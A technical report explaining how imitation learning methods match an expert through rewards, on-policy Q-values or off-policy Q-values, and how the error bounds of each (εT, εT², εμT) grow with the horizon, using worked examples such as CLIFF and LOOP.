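# Three ways to match an expert in imitation learning (rewards, on-policy Q-values, off-policy Q-values) and how their error bounds grow with the horizon

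## What does an imitation learner try to match, and how is its error measured?

In imitation learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by copying an expert. The expert can be a person driving a car, a planning algorithm that plays a video game almost perfectly, or a large language model whose outputs a smaller model learns to reproduce. The learner sees what the expert does but never sees a reward, whereas in reinforcement learning a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for them.

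Imitation learning is often used because it doesn't require writing down a reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could write down the weights for these factors, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

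After training, it is hard to measure how much worse the learner is than the expert, because the reward function is unknown. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by the quantity they match and derives an upper bound on this gap for each kind, of order εT, εμT or εT². These expressions require a few definitions.

### Decisions, rewards and values

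A task such as driving a car along a narrow road with a ditch on either side is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the car's position and heading), a set of actions (steering angles), a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon T is the number of decisions in one episode.

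A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. J(π) is the expected total reward over such trajectories. The imitation gap is J(π_E) − J(π), where π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. The gap can be negative because the expert may not be optimal.

The value Vₜ(s) of a policy is its expected total reward from step t onwards, starting in state s. The action value Qₜ(s, a) is the expected total reward from the same point if a, which can be any action, is taken first and the policy chooses every action after that. Q is therefore the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state, and V is the average of Q over the policy's own actions. The difference Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) is the advantage of a, which measures how much better or worse taking a is than following the policy.

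Suppose the car earns 1 for each step it begins on the road and 0 for each step it begins in the ditch, and that it can never leave the ditch. The expert always stays on the road. With T = 100, swerving off at the first step has an advantage of −99 under the expert's values, because the car loses the reward for every later step. The same swerve at step 90 has an advantage of −10. The recoverability constant μ is the size of the largest such change in total reward that any single action can cause if the expert drives from then on.

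### Matching a reward that nobody has written down

A learner that cannot observe the reward can still compare its average behaviour with the expert's. For any function f of state and action, such as a car's distance from the centre line, recorded drives are enough to estimate the expected total of f along the expert's trajectories. The same total can be defined for the learner's trajectories. Expected values like these are called moments.

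If the two totals agree for every function in some class F, and the true reward belongs to F, then the imitation gap is zero. The learner need not know which member of F the reward is. Abbeel and Ng worked out the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the absolute weights adding up to at most 1. If the learner's vector of expected feature totals lies within distance ε of the expert's, its performance lies within ε of the expert's for every such choice of weights. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the true reward, and does not need to. (Their ε limits the difference in discounted totals, where later steps count for less. That is why no factor of T appears.)

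The class F must be rich enough to represent the true reward, at least approximately. A car that drifts left on half its trips and right on the other half has the same average position as a car that holds the centre, but a greater average distance from the centre. If F contains only position, the drifting car counts as a match for the centred one. When the true reward lies slightly outside the span of the features, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in representing the reward.

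Matching the expert on a whole class of functions can avoid failures caused by fixing one measure of similarity in advance. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, gives the example of an expert who avoids a tree by swerving left half the time and right half the time. Some common measures lead the learner to steer down the middle and hit the tree. In a simulated drone flight through a forest, a learner that matched the mean of the expert's actions crashed into the first tree it met, while one that trained against adversarially chosen functions got through.

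"Adversarially chosen" means that the learner guards against the worst function in the class. If F contains the negative of each of its members, as Swamy and colleagues assume, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f in F of { 𝔼_learner[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − 𝔼_expert[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] },

where 𝔼_learner and 𝔼_expert are averages over trajectories that the learner and the expert generate. The inequality holds because −r is one of the candidates. Swamy and colleagues treat training as a game in which a discriminator looks for the function that best separates the two, and the learner changes its policy to shrink the difference. The matching error ε is the largest difference per step that the discriminator can still find when training stops. They rescale the functions to suit each game, so the same numerical ε can stand for different amounts of reward in different games.

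### The performance difference lemma

A learner can try to match the expert's actions instead of its rewards, but simply counting their disagreements can be a misleading measure of error. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is always to go straight, which is easy to predict. A method that weights all disagreements equally may therefore learn to drive off at once. A sensible count has to weight each disagreement by how much reward it loses.

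The performance difference lemma gives the exact weights. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit it to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, who proved it for tasks without a fixed end, with discounted rewards. Write Vᴱ and Qᴱ for the expert's values and Vᴸ and Qᴸ for the learner's. The lemma then has a learner-state form,

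J(π_E) − J(π) = 𝔼_learner[ Σₜ ( Vᴱₜ(sₜ) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

and an expert-state form,

J(π_E) − J(π) = 𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ( Qᴸₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vᴸₜ(sₜ) ) ].

The learner-state form follows the learner's trajectory, and each step adds what the expert would lose by taking the learner's action once and then following its own policy. The expert-state form follows the expert's trajectory, and each step adds what the learner would gain by taking the expert's action once and then returning to its own policy.

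The proof takes a few lines. For each t from 0 to T, let ρₜ be the hybrid policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Then ρ₀ is the expert and ρ_T is the learner, so

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σₜ [ J(ρₜ₋₁) − J(ρₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to T,

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Now compare two neighbours in this chain. Both ρₜ₋₁ and ρₜ let the learner drive up to step t, so both arrive at the same distribution of states. At step t, ρₜ₋₁ takes the expert's action and ρₜ takes the learner's, and from step t + 1 the expert drives in both cases. Their difference is therefore the average, over states the learner reaches at step t, of Vᴱₜ(sₜ) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, aₜ). Adding up the steps gives the learner-state form. Exchanging the two policies and flipping the sign gives the expert-state form.

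Ross and Bagnell prove the finite-horizon lemma this way. Kakade and Langford get the same cancellation along a single trajectory by adding and subtracting the value of each state visited.

Both forms give the learner's loss exactly, but they divide it differently among the steps. Suppose the learner in the road example swerves into the ditch with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise drives like the expert. Over 100 steps it loses 4.79 points on average. The learner-state form attributes 0.001 × 99 = 0.099 of this loss to the first step, since the expert would have collected 99 more points. The expert-state form attributes about 0.094 to that step, because the learner, which may still swerve later, would have collected only 94.3 more on average. Late in the episode, the learner-state form attributes less loss to each step than the expert-state form does, since the car may already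 be in the ditch, where steering no longer matters.

A learner cannot compute either sum directly, because Qᴱ and Qᴸ both depend on the hidden reward. It can instead guard against the worst function in a class of candidate Q-functions, as it did with rewards. Whether it can use the expert's states or its own depends on what it has access to.

### What the learner has access to

The least demanding setup uses only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. The expert drives some laps while the car records camera images and steering angles, and the learner never drives during training. The usual method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Since the expert visited every state in the data, the learner can work only with the expert-state form.

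In the next setting, the learner has the same recordings and can also act in an environment, either the real road or an accurate simulator. So it can generate its own trajectories and compare their totals with the expert's, as in the inequality for rewards above. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) does this with a neural network as discriminator. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, also belongs to this setting.

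Some methods also need an interactive expert. The learner acts, and the expert then says what they would have done in each state the learner reached. DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, adds these answers to a growing dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats. Because the answers provide the expert's actions in the learner's states, the learner-state form can be used. Such access to an expert can be expensive or impossible to arrange, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recordings alone remains the dominant practice.

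The learner does not observe the reward in any of these settings, though some related methods relax this restriction. In AggreVaTe (Ross and Bagnell, 2014), the learner tries an action, the expert takes over, and the learner observes the total reward for the rest of the episode. This is far more informative than the expert's choice of action.

### Notation, and two meanings of H

The literature has no common terminology for these arrangements. Swamy calls the three offline, online and interactive, while Foster and colleagues use "online" for the one with an interactive expert. The symbols are more confusing, because H is the recoverability constant in the 2021 paper and the horizon in most later papers. H therefore means the recoverability constant in a bound of "εHT" and the horizon in a bound of "μH".

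| Paper | Horizon | Recoverability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | T | u | costs between 0 and 1 per step |
| Swamy and colleagues | T | H | rewards between −1 and 1 per step |
| Foster and colleagues | H | μ | total reward between 0 and R |
| Viano and colleagues | H | not used | total reward between 0 and Q_max |

In this report, T is the horizon and μ is recoverability, even where a paper uses different letters. Abbeel and Ng use μ for expected feature totals, and Kakade and Langford use it for a distribution of starting states. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed.

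How serious a given loss of reward is depends on the range of the total reward. With dense rewards, the total can grow in proportion to the horizon T, as it does for a car that earns a point per step. With sparse rewards, the total stays within a fixed range R regardless of the episode's length, as when a language model writes a long solution and earns 1 or 0 for the final answer. A loss of 5 points is small in a dense task of 1,000 steps, but it can't occur in a task scored 0 or 1.

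### Small errors over a long horizon

The central difficulty arose in practice with ALVINN, an early self-driving system in which a small neural network steered a converted Chevy van from camera images. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau trained the network in about five minutes on a person's driving. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back from the edge, which the network would need to do once it strayed. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 extra views in which the van appeared off-centre, and worked out the corrective steering for each. These corrections served as expert answers for states the expert had never visited.

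Without such a remedy, errors compound, because a mistake takes the learner to a state unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Building on Ross and Bagnell (2010), Ross and colleagues show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors are a common reason for having a robot carry out several actions each time it queries its policy, so that it has fewer decisions to get wrong.

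On the narrow road, a learner that swerves with probability 0.001 per step loses 4.79 points over 100 steps and 18.6 over 200. The loss nearly quadruples because the learner has twice as many chances to leave the road and, on average, about twice as many steps left to lose when it does. If the ditch were a shoulder from which the car returned after one step, the losses would fall to about 0.1 and 0.2. But a learner trained only on the middle of the road may not be able to steer back, and would then keep losing points on the shoulder as it would in the ditch.

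A bound of order εT², written O(εT²), means that the gap never exceeds C·εT² for some constant C that is the same for all horizons. In the ditch example, C = ½ is enough. Because the notation omits C, it doesn't show which of two methods is better at a particular T. The bound is only an upper limit, and the usual loss may be far lower. The limit can even exceed the largest possible loss. For example, with ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, εT² is 10,000, but the car can lose at most 1,000 points.

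A matching lower bound, written Ω(εT²), means that the loss grows that fast on at least one problem. The loss may grow more slowly on other problems, and if the lower bound applies to only one algorithm, a better algorithm may avoid this growth with the same data. Both kinds of bound are stated for a given ε, so if that ε is harder to reach on longer tasks, the actual loss can grow faster than T².

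## How does one performance gap give three matching problems and three bounds?

The imitation gap has three exact expressions: its definition in terms of rewards and the two forms of the performance difference lemma. In each, Swamy and colleagues replace the hidden reward or Q-function with the worst member of a class that contains it. This turns the equation into an upper bound that a learner can try to shrink.

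### Three expansions of the gap

For rewards, the result is the inequality given above for a class F, here called F_r:

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ max over f in F_r of { 𝔼_learner[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − 𝔼_expert[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] }.

The functions f in F_r have values between −1 and 1. f can be thought of as a cost function that is high where the learner goes and the expert doesn't. The learner must be able to act in the environment, but it never has to query the expert.

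For the other two expansions, let f(s, π) be the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in state s. The learner's value Vᴸ(s) is then Qᴸ(s, π), and the expert-state form becomes

J(π_E) − J(π) = 𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ( Qᴸₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Qᴸₜ(sₜ, π) ) ]

≤ max over f in F_Q of 𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ( f(sₜ, π) − f(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

Here −Qᴸ is the candidate that makes the inequality true. Since the learner's policy changes during training, F_Q must contain the Q-functions of every policy the learner might adopt, under every candidate reward. A Q-value adds up at most T rewards of size at most 1, so these functions range from −T to T. F_Q can be a far more complicated class than F_r, because a Q-function depends on how the environment responds and on everything the policy does later. However, recordings are enough to evaluate the formula.

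The learner-state form gives

J(π_E) − J(π) = 𝔼_learner[ Σₜ ( Qᴱₜ(sₜ, π_E) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

≤ max over f in F_E of 𝔼_learner[ Σₜ ( f(sₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, π_E) ) ].

F_E only has to contain the expert's Q-function for each candidate reward and for its negative. Their values lie between −Q̄ and Q̄, where Q̄ is at most T and may be much smaller. Evaluating f(sₜ, π_E) in the learner's states requires an environment and an interactive expert.

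Q-values depend on the step as well as the state, though the notation doesn't show this. On the road with the ditch, the same swerve loses 99 points at step 1 and 10 at step 90. A single function f(s, a) can represent both values only if the state includes the step number. Viano and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the adversary choose a separate Q-function for each step and adding up the results.

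### Payoffs and approximate equilibria

Each expansion gives the game between learner and discriminator a different payoff, which the learner tries to make small and the discriminator tries to make large. The payoffs are averages per step:

U₁(π, f) = (1/T) { 𝔼_learner[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − 𝔼_expert[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] } for reward matching,

U₂(π, f) = (1/T) 𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ( f(sₜ, π) − f(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] for off-policy Q matching,

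U₃(π, f) = (1/T) 𝔼_learner[ Σₜ ( f(sₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, π_E) ) ] for on-policy Q matching.

The discriminator chooses from a class F of rescaled functions, with rewards divided by 2 and Q-functions by 2T. Every f in F then lies between −½ and ½, and no payoff can exceed 1 in absolute value. Most of the difference between the bounds comes from undoing this division.

Both halves of the payoff are necessary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, point out that searching only for a reward under which the expert does well could produce a constant. Every policy is optimal for a constant reward, so it gives no information about how to drive. In the game, a constant f gives the discriminator zero payoff because the two halves cancel.

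A pair (π̂, f̂) is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε/2 by changing its own choice while the other keeps to its own:

max over f of U(π̂, f) − ε/2 ≤ U(π̂, f̂) ≤ min over π of U(π, f̂) + ε/2.

If the learner plays the expert's policy, the payoff is 0 in all three games whatever f is, since the formula then subtracts a quantity from itself. So the minimum on the right is at most 0, provided that π_E is among the policies the learner can choose. Joining the two ends of the chain gives

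max over f of U(π̂, f) ≤ ε.

The three upper bounds follow from this inequality, where ε is the matching error in the rescaled units of the game.

### Where each factor of the bounds comes from

For reward matching, any g in F_r equals 2f for some f in F. Therefore

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ max over f in F of { 𝔼_learner[Σₜ 2f(sₜ, aₜ)] − 𝔼_expert[Σₜ 2f(sₜ, aₜ)] }

= 2T · max over f of U₁(π̂, f) ≤ 2εT.

The 2 undoes the rescaling, and the T turns an average per step back into a total. Nothing else depends on the horizon. If the learner leaves the road early, the payoff already counts the reward it loses on all its later steps in the ditch, because U₁ includes the states the learner visits.

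For off-policy Q matching, each g in F_Q equals 2T·f for some f in F, so

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ max over f in F of 𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ( 2T f(sₜ, π̂) − 2T f(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

= 2T² · max over f of U₂(π̂, f) ≤ 2εT².

One factor of T again counts the steps, and the other is the size of a Q-value, which measures how much reward may depend on a single action.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why the second T is hard to avoid with recordings alone. In a driving version of it, two cars each swerve onto a shoulder with probability 0.001 per step. One steers back immediately and the other stays there. As before, they lose about 0.1 and 4.79 points over 100 steps. The expert never visits the shoulder, so the two cars behave identically in every recorded state, and U₂ is the same for both whichever f the discriminator picks. The discriminator may pick the Q-function of the car that stays on the shoulder,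 in which case the bound for the car that steers back is also at least 4.79.

On-policy Q matching also involves a factor of 2T² at first, but its payoffs have a smaller range. Swamy and colleagues define the recoverability constant μ so that

|f(s, a) − f(s, π_E)| < μ for every state s, action a and function f in F_E.

After division by 2T, U₃ can't exceed μ/(2T) in size. They also assume a solver whose accuracy is relative to the range of the game: if payoffs lie between −k and k, a solver of accuracy ε returns a kε-approximate equilibrium. In the other two games k is 1, which is why it did not appear above. Here k is μ/(2T), and

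J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ max over f in F of 𝔼_learner[ Σₜ ( 2T f(sₜ, aₜ) − 2T f(sₜ, π_E) ) ]

= 2T² · max over f of U₃(π̂, f) ≤ 2T² · εμ/(2T) = εμT.

In the first of these lines, the printed proof averages over the expert's trajectories, both in the 2021 paper and in the version in Swamy's *Efficient Interactive Learning* (2026). This must be a misprint, because aₜ would then be the expert's action, the two terms would cancel on average for every f, and the line would imply that no learner ever does worse than the expert. The argument works if the average is over the learner's trajectories instead.

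So μ appears in the bound because ε is, by convention, a fraction of the payoff's range. If ε were the solver's error in absolute units, the same steps would give 2εT², as with off-policy Q matching. The convention is still sensible because it makes ε behave like an error rate, as in the DAgger case below.

We can check the bounds on the car that swerves into the ditch with probability 0.001. Suppose the discriminator can choose only the true function or its negative. In the reward game, the gap of 4.79 points then becomes a payoff of 4.79/(2T) = 0.024, and multiplying by 2T recovers 4.79. In both Q games, the payoff is 4.79/(2T²) = 0.00024, and multiplying by 2T² recovers the gap. With μ = 99, the on-policy payoff can be at most 0.495, so the relative error is 0.00048, and εμT is again 4.79. With a richer class, the discriminator may find a function that separates the two drivers more sharply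 than the true one does, which makes the bound larger than the real loss.

This definition of μ covers every candidate reward, not only the true one. Suppose every candidate rewards only smooth steering. Swerving into the ditch then loses reward only for one jerk of the wheel, because the expert goes straight afterward, and μ is about 1 even though the car never gets out. Adding a candidate that rewards being on the road raises μ to 99. Swamy and colleagues stress that recoverability depends on both the expert and the class of functions, whereas earlier work had treated it as a property of the expert alone.

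### Where existing algorithms fit

Most imitation methods were not designed as games of this kind, and some fit the scheme better than others.

| | Reward matching | Off-policy Q matching | On-policy Q matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of states | learner and expert trajectories | expert trajectories | learner trajectories |
| Functions before rescaling | rewards, −1 to 1 | Q-values of any learner policy, −T to T | expert's Q-values, −Q̄ to Q̄ |
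| Learner acts in environment | yes | no | yes |
| Interactive expert | no | no | yes |
| Upper bound on the gap | 2εT | 2εT² | εμT |
| Examples | GAIL, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, SQIL | behaviour cloning, ValueDICE | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

Behaviour cloning has no discriminator. It usually minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's recorded action. It belongs with off-policy Q matching because a low cloning error keeps the difference between learner and expert small for every discriminator f. Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in a given state. In a state where the learner errs with probability q, f(s, π) − f(s, π_E) is at most q, since f varies by no more than 1. Averaged over the recordings, this means U₂ is at most the learner's error rate on the expert's states. The logarithmic loss is at least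 as large as this error rate, because −log p ≥ 1 − p. A cloned policy with error rate ε therefore has a gap of at most 2εT². For the swerving car, this bound is 20 points, and the true loss is 4.79.

The same calculation, applied to the states the learner visits, covers DAgger, which trains on the expert's answers in those states. If the learner errs with probability ε per step there, U₃ is at most εμ/(2T), and the gap is at most εμT. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) states both results in one lemma. The gap is at most the horizon times the total disagreement between the policies along the expert's trajectories. Under μ-recoverability, it is also at most μ times their total disagreement along the learner's trajectories.

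AggreVaTe uses the learner-state form more directly. It has access to the expert's later rewards, so it can estimate Qᴱ and doesn't have to account for a whole class of candidates. In its analysis, the constant Q_max plays the same role as μ.

ValueDICE starts from the same objective as reward-matching methods and rewrites it so that it needs only recordings. Swamy and colleagues use a similar substitution to derive an algorithm of their own, AdVIL (adversarial value-moment imitation learning), and the algebra shows how closely the games are related. Choose any function v(s, a), count it as zero after step T, and set

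f(sₜ, aₜ) = v(sₜ, aₜ) − 𝔼[ v(sₜ₊₁, π) ].

Along the learner's trajectories, the v-term subtracted at each step cancels the one added at the next, and the whole sum of f shrinks to the average of v(s₁, π). Along the expert's trajectories nothing cancels, because the expert's actions differ from those of π. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so the difference between the two sums is

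𝔼_expert[ Σₜ ( v(sₜ, π) − v(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

which is T times the off-policy payoff. The function v is the learner's Q-function for the cost f. If f is at most 1 in size, v can be as large as T. A reward-matching problem thus becomes an off-policy Q problem by a change of variables, but the discriminator now has to choose among much larger functions.

ValueDICE's version of this objective also contains the average of an exponential, which is hard to estimate from few samples. Swamy and colleagues suggest this is one reason it sometimes does worse than plain cloning. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Li and colleagues also found in 2022 that all of ValueDICE's gains over a strong cloning baseline come from differences in network design and regularization.

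Among reward-matching methods, GAIL trains a policy to visit states and actions with the same distribution as the expert. It measures the mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions, rather than by the largest difference in an expected total, so Swamy and colleagues describe GAIL and similar methods as solving the reward game "or a related game". Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the most random policy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's. Wang and colleagues show that this is the reward game with a bonus for randomness. To enforce the equalities, the discriminator chooses a weight for each feature. With the weights fixed, the learner has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with that bonus added.

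SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) is a weaker member of the group. It runs reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for matching the expert's data, so its discriminator does not change with the learner's behavior. Without discriminator updates, it has no guarantee on the quality of its solution and may need to stop training early. Swamy and colleagues propose AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning), which in a simple case gives a reward of 1 at each expert data point and a penalty along the learner's earlier trajectories where they do not match the expert's.

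A fourth combination puts Q-functions and state values into the reward payoff U₁. Its upper bound is 4εT², so it has no advantage over reward matching when reward matching is possible. It may still be useful when the recordings show the expert's states but not its actions, because a learner can't evaluate a reward that depends on unseen actions, but the value function V depends only on the state.

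Swamy and colleagues tested the new algorithms on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. AdVIL matched ValueDICE and cloning on most tasks with about a tenth of ValueDICE's computation, and AdRIL outperformed GAIL on both robots. These results are weak evidence about the growth rates because the experiments varied the amount of data and practice but not the horizon. The tasks were also easy enough that cloning nearly matched the expert with 25 demonstrations, scoring 2,083 to the expert's 2,154 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 to the expert's 2,585 on Ant.

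### What the framework assumes

The framework assumes that the discriminator's class contains the true reward, or the relevant Q-function, after rescaling, and that the players can evaluate these functions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers an expert who sees context that is hidden from the learner. The functions depend on that context, so the learner can't compute the payoffs or solve the games directly.

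The second sort concerns the learner. Its policies must form a convex set, roughly meaning that a blend of two allowed policies is also allowed, and the set must contain π_E. The set of all policies meets both conditions, but the set that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally does not. Wang and colleagues note that the game isn't convex in the policy, then set the issue aside. The proofs above used π_E only once, to show that an approximate equilibrium leaves the discriminator at most ε. The bounds still hold if a learner reaches that level in some other way. In practice, a discriminator that is itself a trained network may miss the worst function and find an ε that is too small.

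Wang and colleagues attribute ε to a limited number of demonstrations, imperfect optimization and a policy class that doesn't contain the expert. The bounds combine all three into a single number and don't give the number of demonstrations needed to make it small.

### Computing an equilibrium

Swamy and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium can be found in all three games, given certain subroutines. Their theorem relies on no-regret algorithms, which choose an option in each round, then receive the losses of all the options, and over time do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Swamy gives an example with three options. The first has a loss of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, the second does the reverse, and the third always has a loss of 0.01. An algorithm that always picks the option that had zero loss in the previous round has a loss of 1 in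 every round. A no-regret algorithm must do about as well as the third option in the long run.

In the version they call primal, the learner picks its policies π¹, …, πᴺ with a no-regret algorithm, and the discriminator answers each πⁱ with the function fⁱ that gives the largest payoff against it. After enough rounds the average regret is at most ε, so

(1/N) Σᵢ U(πⁱ, fⁱ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ U(π, fⁱ) + ε ≤ ε.

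The last step holds because the expert's policy would have scored 0 in every round. At least one round is no worse than the average. In that round, fⁱ was the discriminator's best response to πⁱ, so no function scores more than ε against πⁱ, and πⁱ is the policy to keep.

The dual version swaps the roles, so the discriminator uses the no-regret algorithm and the learner gives a best response. Best responses tend to change abruptly as f changes, which makes it hard to extract a single good policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for randomness, weighted by ε / (2T(ln|S| + ln|A|)), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bonus then contributes at most ε/2 to the final payoff.

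With either version, the number of rounds is polynomial in 1/ε, T, ln|S| and ln|A|. The theorem assumes finitely many states and an unrestricted policy class, although the primal argument works without finiteness. It bounds only the number of rounds and assumes a subroutine that finds the best response in each one. In dual reward matching, that subroutine has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each round, which can be exponentially hard in T.

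In on-policy Q matching, U₃ averages over the states the learner visits. These change whenever the policy does, so a no-regret learner needs new trajectories and new answers from the expert to evaluate each small change. DAgger and DAeQuIL, the 2021 paper's variant of it with adversarially chosen functions, instead keep the states from earlier rounds, which strictly speaking solves a different problem. Swamy and colleagues show that DAeQuIL still reaches an approximate equilibrium if the learner can represent the expert. If it can't, the result also requires that some single policy in the class match the expert's moments on the states that any policy in the class visits.

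Viano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 with an algorithm called OVI, which trains the policy one step of the episode at a time. The distribution of states at step t depends only on the policies for steps 1 to t − 1. Once those policies are fixed, a no-regret learner can play the game for step t against an adversarial Q-function without changing that distribution, then go on to the next step. OVI needs a class of Q-functions that contains Qᴱ, but not a policy class that contains the expert.

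## How tight are the three bounds, and can their errors be compared?

An upper bound is tight if some learner loses that much. To check whether 2εT, 2εT² and εμT are tight, Swamy and colleagues use CLIFF and LOOP, two problems small enough to work through by hand. In these problems we can also calculate all three matching errors for a single policy, which shows how differently the three games measure error.

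### CLIFF and LOOP

In CLIFF, a walker follows the top of a cliff. The action a₁ continues along the top, and a₂ leads over the edge to a state that the walker can never leave. The walker loses 1 point for taking a₂ and 1 point for every later step at the bottom, whatever it does there. The expert always takes a₁ and loses nothing. A learner that takes a₂ at the first step loses 1 point for the action and T − 1 points over the rest of the episode, or T in total. This example is the same as the road with the ditch, except that the wrong action also loses a point.

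LOOP, which Swamy and colleagues take from Ross and colleagues, has three states. Each episode starts in s₀, where a₁ leads to s₁ and a₂ leads to s₂. The learner earns a point for each step it begins in s₁. The expert goes straight to s₁ and stays there. An expert placed in s₂ could reach s₁ with one correct action, but the expert never visits s₂, so the recordings don't show what to do there. A learner trained only on the recordings might leave s₂ immediately or stay there until the episode ends.

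With T = 100, a learner whose first action is wrong loses 100 points in CLIFF. In LOOP, it loses 99 points if it never returns and 1 point if it returns at once. The recoverability constant μ is defined with the expert taking over after the mistake, so μ is 100 in CLIFF and 1 in LOOP, whatever the learner would do in s₂.

### The published lower bounds

Swamy and colleagues use CLIFF for all three lower bounds. For reward matching, suppose the learner takes a₂ at the first step with probability ε and otherwise copies the expert. The discriminator can penalize both the wrong action and every later step at the bottom, so the average difference it measures is about ε per step. The learner loses T points with probability ε, so its expected loss is εT.

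For off-policy Q matching, the learner takes a₂ at the first step with probability εT instead. The recordings contain only states at the top of the cliff, so the discriminator can penalize the learner only for its first action. The difference at that step is at most εT, or ε when averaged over T steps. The expected loss is εT × T = εT².

For on-policy Q matching, Swamy and colleagues reuse the reward-matching example, arguing that the expert would also be stuck at the bottom. This gives a lower bound of order εT, while the upper bound is of order εμT.

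These results concern the worst policy with a given matching error ε. They show that ε alone can't guarantee a smaller loss, and in that sense they apply to every algorithm of each kind. But a particular algorithm may reach a smaller ε, or find a better policy with the same ε.

In the off-policy example, εT is a probability, so ε can't exceed 1/T. An error rate can shrink as the task gets longer and still exceed that limit. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* considers a learner on CLIFF that goes over the edge at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The paper's formula for the loss omits the chance that the learner has already fallen. When that chance is included, the learner is still at the top at the start of step t with probability 1/t, so it spends about 5.2 of 100 steps there, or 7.5 of 1,000. Its average error rate on the expert's states is 4.2% over 100 steps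 and 0.65% over 1,000, but it loses nearly everything in both cases.

The quadratic lower bound for behaviour cloning is older than the moment-matching framework. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Ross and Bagnell in which the learner's expected cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's cost, plus εT². The learner incurs the maximum cost of T with probability εT and otherwise does as well as the expert. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, works out a LOOP version in which the learner goes to s₂ with probability εT and stays there. Its error rate on the expert's states is ε, because it can err there only at the first of T steps. On average, it loses εT(T − 1) points.

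Ross and colleagues also cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) that involves no physical environment. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate ε. When it later has to use its own previous output instead, its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.7 mistakes in 100 items and 17.7 in 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if the program always had the correct previous item. The number of mistakes grows almost quadratically while εT is small. In very long sequences, the program gets about half the items wrong, so the number grows only linearly.

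### Three matching errors for the same policy

The lower bounds for reward matching and off-policy Q matching use different policies on CLIFF, one that goes over the edge with probability ε and another that does so with probability εT. We can compare the errors themselves by keeping the policy fixed. Suppose T = 100 and the learner takes the wrong action at the first step with probability p = 0.01. On CLIFF it makes no other mistakes. On LOOP it copies the expert in s₁, and after a wrong first action it either stays in s₂ or returns at once.

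The calculation also requires a class of functions for the discriminator. If the candidate rewards are the true reward and its negative, the class for off-policy Q matching contains the Q-functions of every policy under these two rewards, while the class for on-policy Q matching contains only the expert's Q-functions.

For reward matching, the payoff is the loss divided by 2T = 200. On CLIFF the loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so ε is 0.005. On LOOP, if the learner never returns, the loss is 0.99 and ε is 0.00495. If it does return, the loss is 0.01 and ε is 0.00005.

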